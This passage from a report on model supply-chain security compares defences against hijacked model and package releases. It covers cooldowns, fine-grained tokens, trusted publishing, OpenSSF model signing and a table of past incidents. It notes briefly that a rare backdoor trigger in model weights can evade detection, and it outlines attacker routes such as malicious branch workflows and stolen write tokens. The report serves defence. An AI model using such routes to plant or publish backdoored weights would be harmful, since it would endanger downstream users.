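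Pinning also doesn't protect someone who first downloads the model after the attack and pins the malicious commit. They could apply a manual cooldown by choosing an older commit, but the commit's date isn't reliable enough for this. Git lets whoever creates a commit set its date, and the Trivy attacker used copied dates as a disguise. An automatic cooldown for models would need the hub's own record of when each commit arrived.

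Even a reliable cooldown would help mainly against malicious code or obvious damage to the model's performance. Waiting a week makes no difference if nobody can find a rare trigger in the weights.

### Limiting who can change a model

Hugging Face lets administrators of organisations on its paid plans block ordinary read and write tokens from the organisation's repositories and accept only fine-grained ones, which members have to limit to chosen resources. They can also require an administrator to approve each token. A policy like this would probably have made many of the organisation-wide write tokens that Lasso Security found in 2023 useless to a thief. Small research groups without a paid plan have to rely on their members to be careful with their tokens.

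For automated uploads with a stored token, Hugging Face recommends a fine-grained token that covers only the target repository. Since June 2026, publishers have also been able to upload without a stored token. Hugging Face presents this method as equivalent to Trusted Publishing on PyPI and npm, and its *Trusted Publishers* describes a nearly identical exchange, in which the workflow sends a signed identity token and the hub returns a write token for one repository.

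| | PyPI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| How long the token lasts | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| What the publisher must name | Repository and workflow file | Repository, with branch and workflow file recommended |
| Where the workflow can run | A few supported services | Any service that issues standard identity tokens |
| What outsiders can check | A signed attestation, if the project supplies one | A commit from a special system user |

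The longer list of services matters for models because a company may upload a checkpoint from the cloud machines that trained it rather than from GitHub. The hub accepts identities from Amazon's and Google's clouds and from the company's own login system.

If a company names only its GitHub repository and leaves out the optional branch and workflow file, any workflow on any branch of that repository can publish the model. LiteLLM's attacker pushed new branches with malicious workflows to steal secrets, and the same method would let an attacker publish the model. The hub requires exact matches, so naming the branch and workflow file prevents this unless the attacker can change the protected branch.

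Anyone with the write role on a model can add a trusted publisher. An intruder who took over the account of a member with that role could authorise their own workflow and keep publishing after the company had revoked the member's tokens. A company cleaning up after an attack therefore needs to check its trusted publishers as well as its tokens. The hub records each added publisher in its audit log.

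When a workflow publishes this way, the repository's history shows a system user and a reference to the workflow's identity. If every previous update came from the system user, a new weights file uploaded under an employee's name could serve as a warning, much like a missing attestation. But people downloading the model have to trust the hub's record, because it isn't a signature they can check independently.

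### Signing a model

A signature can provide that independent check. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a specification for signing models, and Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer have worked on the signing software. The program hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest, signs the manifest and stores the result in a separate file that accompanies the model.

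To verify the model, the user's program recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed list. One signature therefore covers the weights, configuration, tokenizer, chat template and custom code.

The publisher can sign with its own key, with a certificate or through Sigstore. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025), by Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues, argues for using Sigstore to sign models and record the signatures in a public log. It lists the replacement of a model with something malicious among the main risks of the current system.

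A signature can stop a hijacker only if the hijacker doesn't control the system that signs. If a company signs its models on a separate machine, an attacker who steals its write token for the hub can upload altered weights but can't produce the company's signature for them. Users who require that signature will reject the model. If the company's automated pipeline both signs and uploads, and the attacker controls the pipeline, the altered model will have a valid signature, as LiteLLM 1.107.0 did.

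Users also need to know whose signature to expect. Otherwise, an attacker could delete the signature or replace it with their own, and a program that checks only for any valid signature would accept the replacement.

Few publishers seem to sign their models. NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue in 2025, but there is no good count of signed models on Hugging Face. Verifying signatures is probably even rarer. Hugging Face's usual loading functions don't require a signature, and Nguyen and colleagues found no checks of a model's origin among the common patterns in the programs they studied. Signing a model today therefore protects only the few users who check the signature.

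### The safeguards compared

The table shows whether each safeguard would have stopped the attack as it happened. An attacker who fails on one route may still try another. The last column assumes that someone has stolen a write token and replaced a popular checkpoint. No attack of this kind has been confirmed.

| Safeguard | Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Replaced checkpoint |
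|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Publishing, with old tokens deleted | No; already published this way | Yes | Yes, for the direct upload | No; already published this way | Yes, if no member keeps a write token |
| No shared cache in release builds | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Pinned build tools | No | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Publishing secrets kept out of other jobs | No | Probably | Probably, if a build leaked the token | Perhaps; engineers' tokens were among the build secrets | Only if a build leaked the token |
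| Release approval that the intruder can't give or remove | 8.3.41 only | No; bypassed the workflow | No; bypassed the workflow | Probably | Only if direct uploads need approval too |
| Narrow tokens for bots and agents | Perhaps; a bot started 8.3.41 | No | Unclear | Probably | Limits how many models the thief can change |
| Quick revocation of exposed credentials | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if someone notices the leak in time |
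| Users check attestations or signatures | No | Yes, by comparing with earlier releases | No; nothing to compare with | No | Yes, if the publisher signs elsewhere and users know the signer |
| Lock file or pinned commit | Yes, until the next update | Yes, until the next update | Yes, until the next update | Yes, until the next update | Yes, until the next update |
| Three-day cooldown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for PyPI, no for container images | Perhaps for malicious code; unlikely for a rare trigger |
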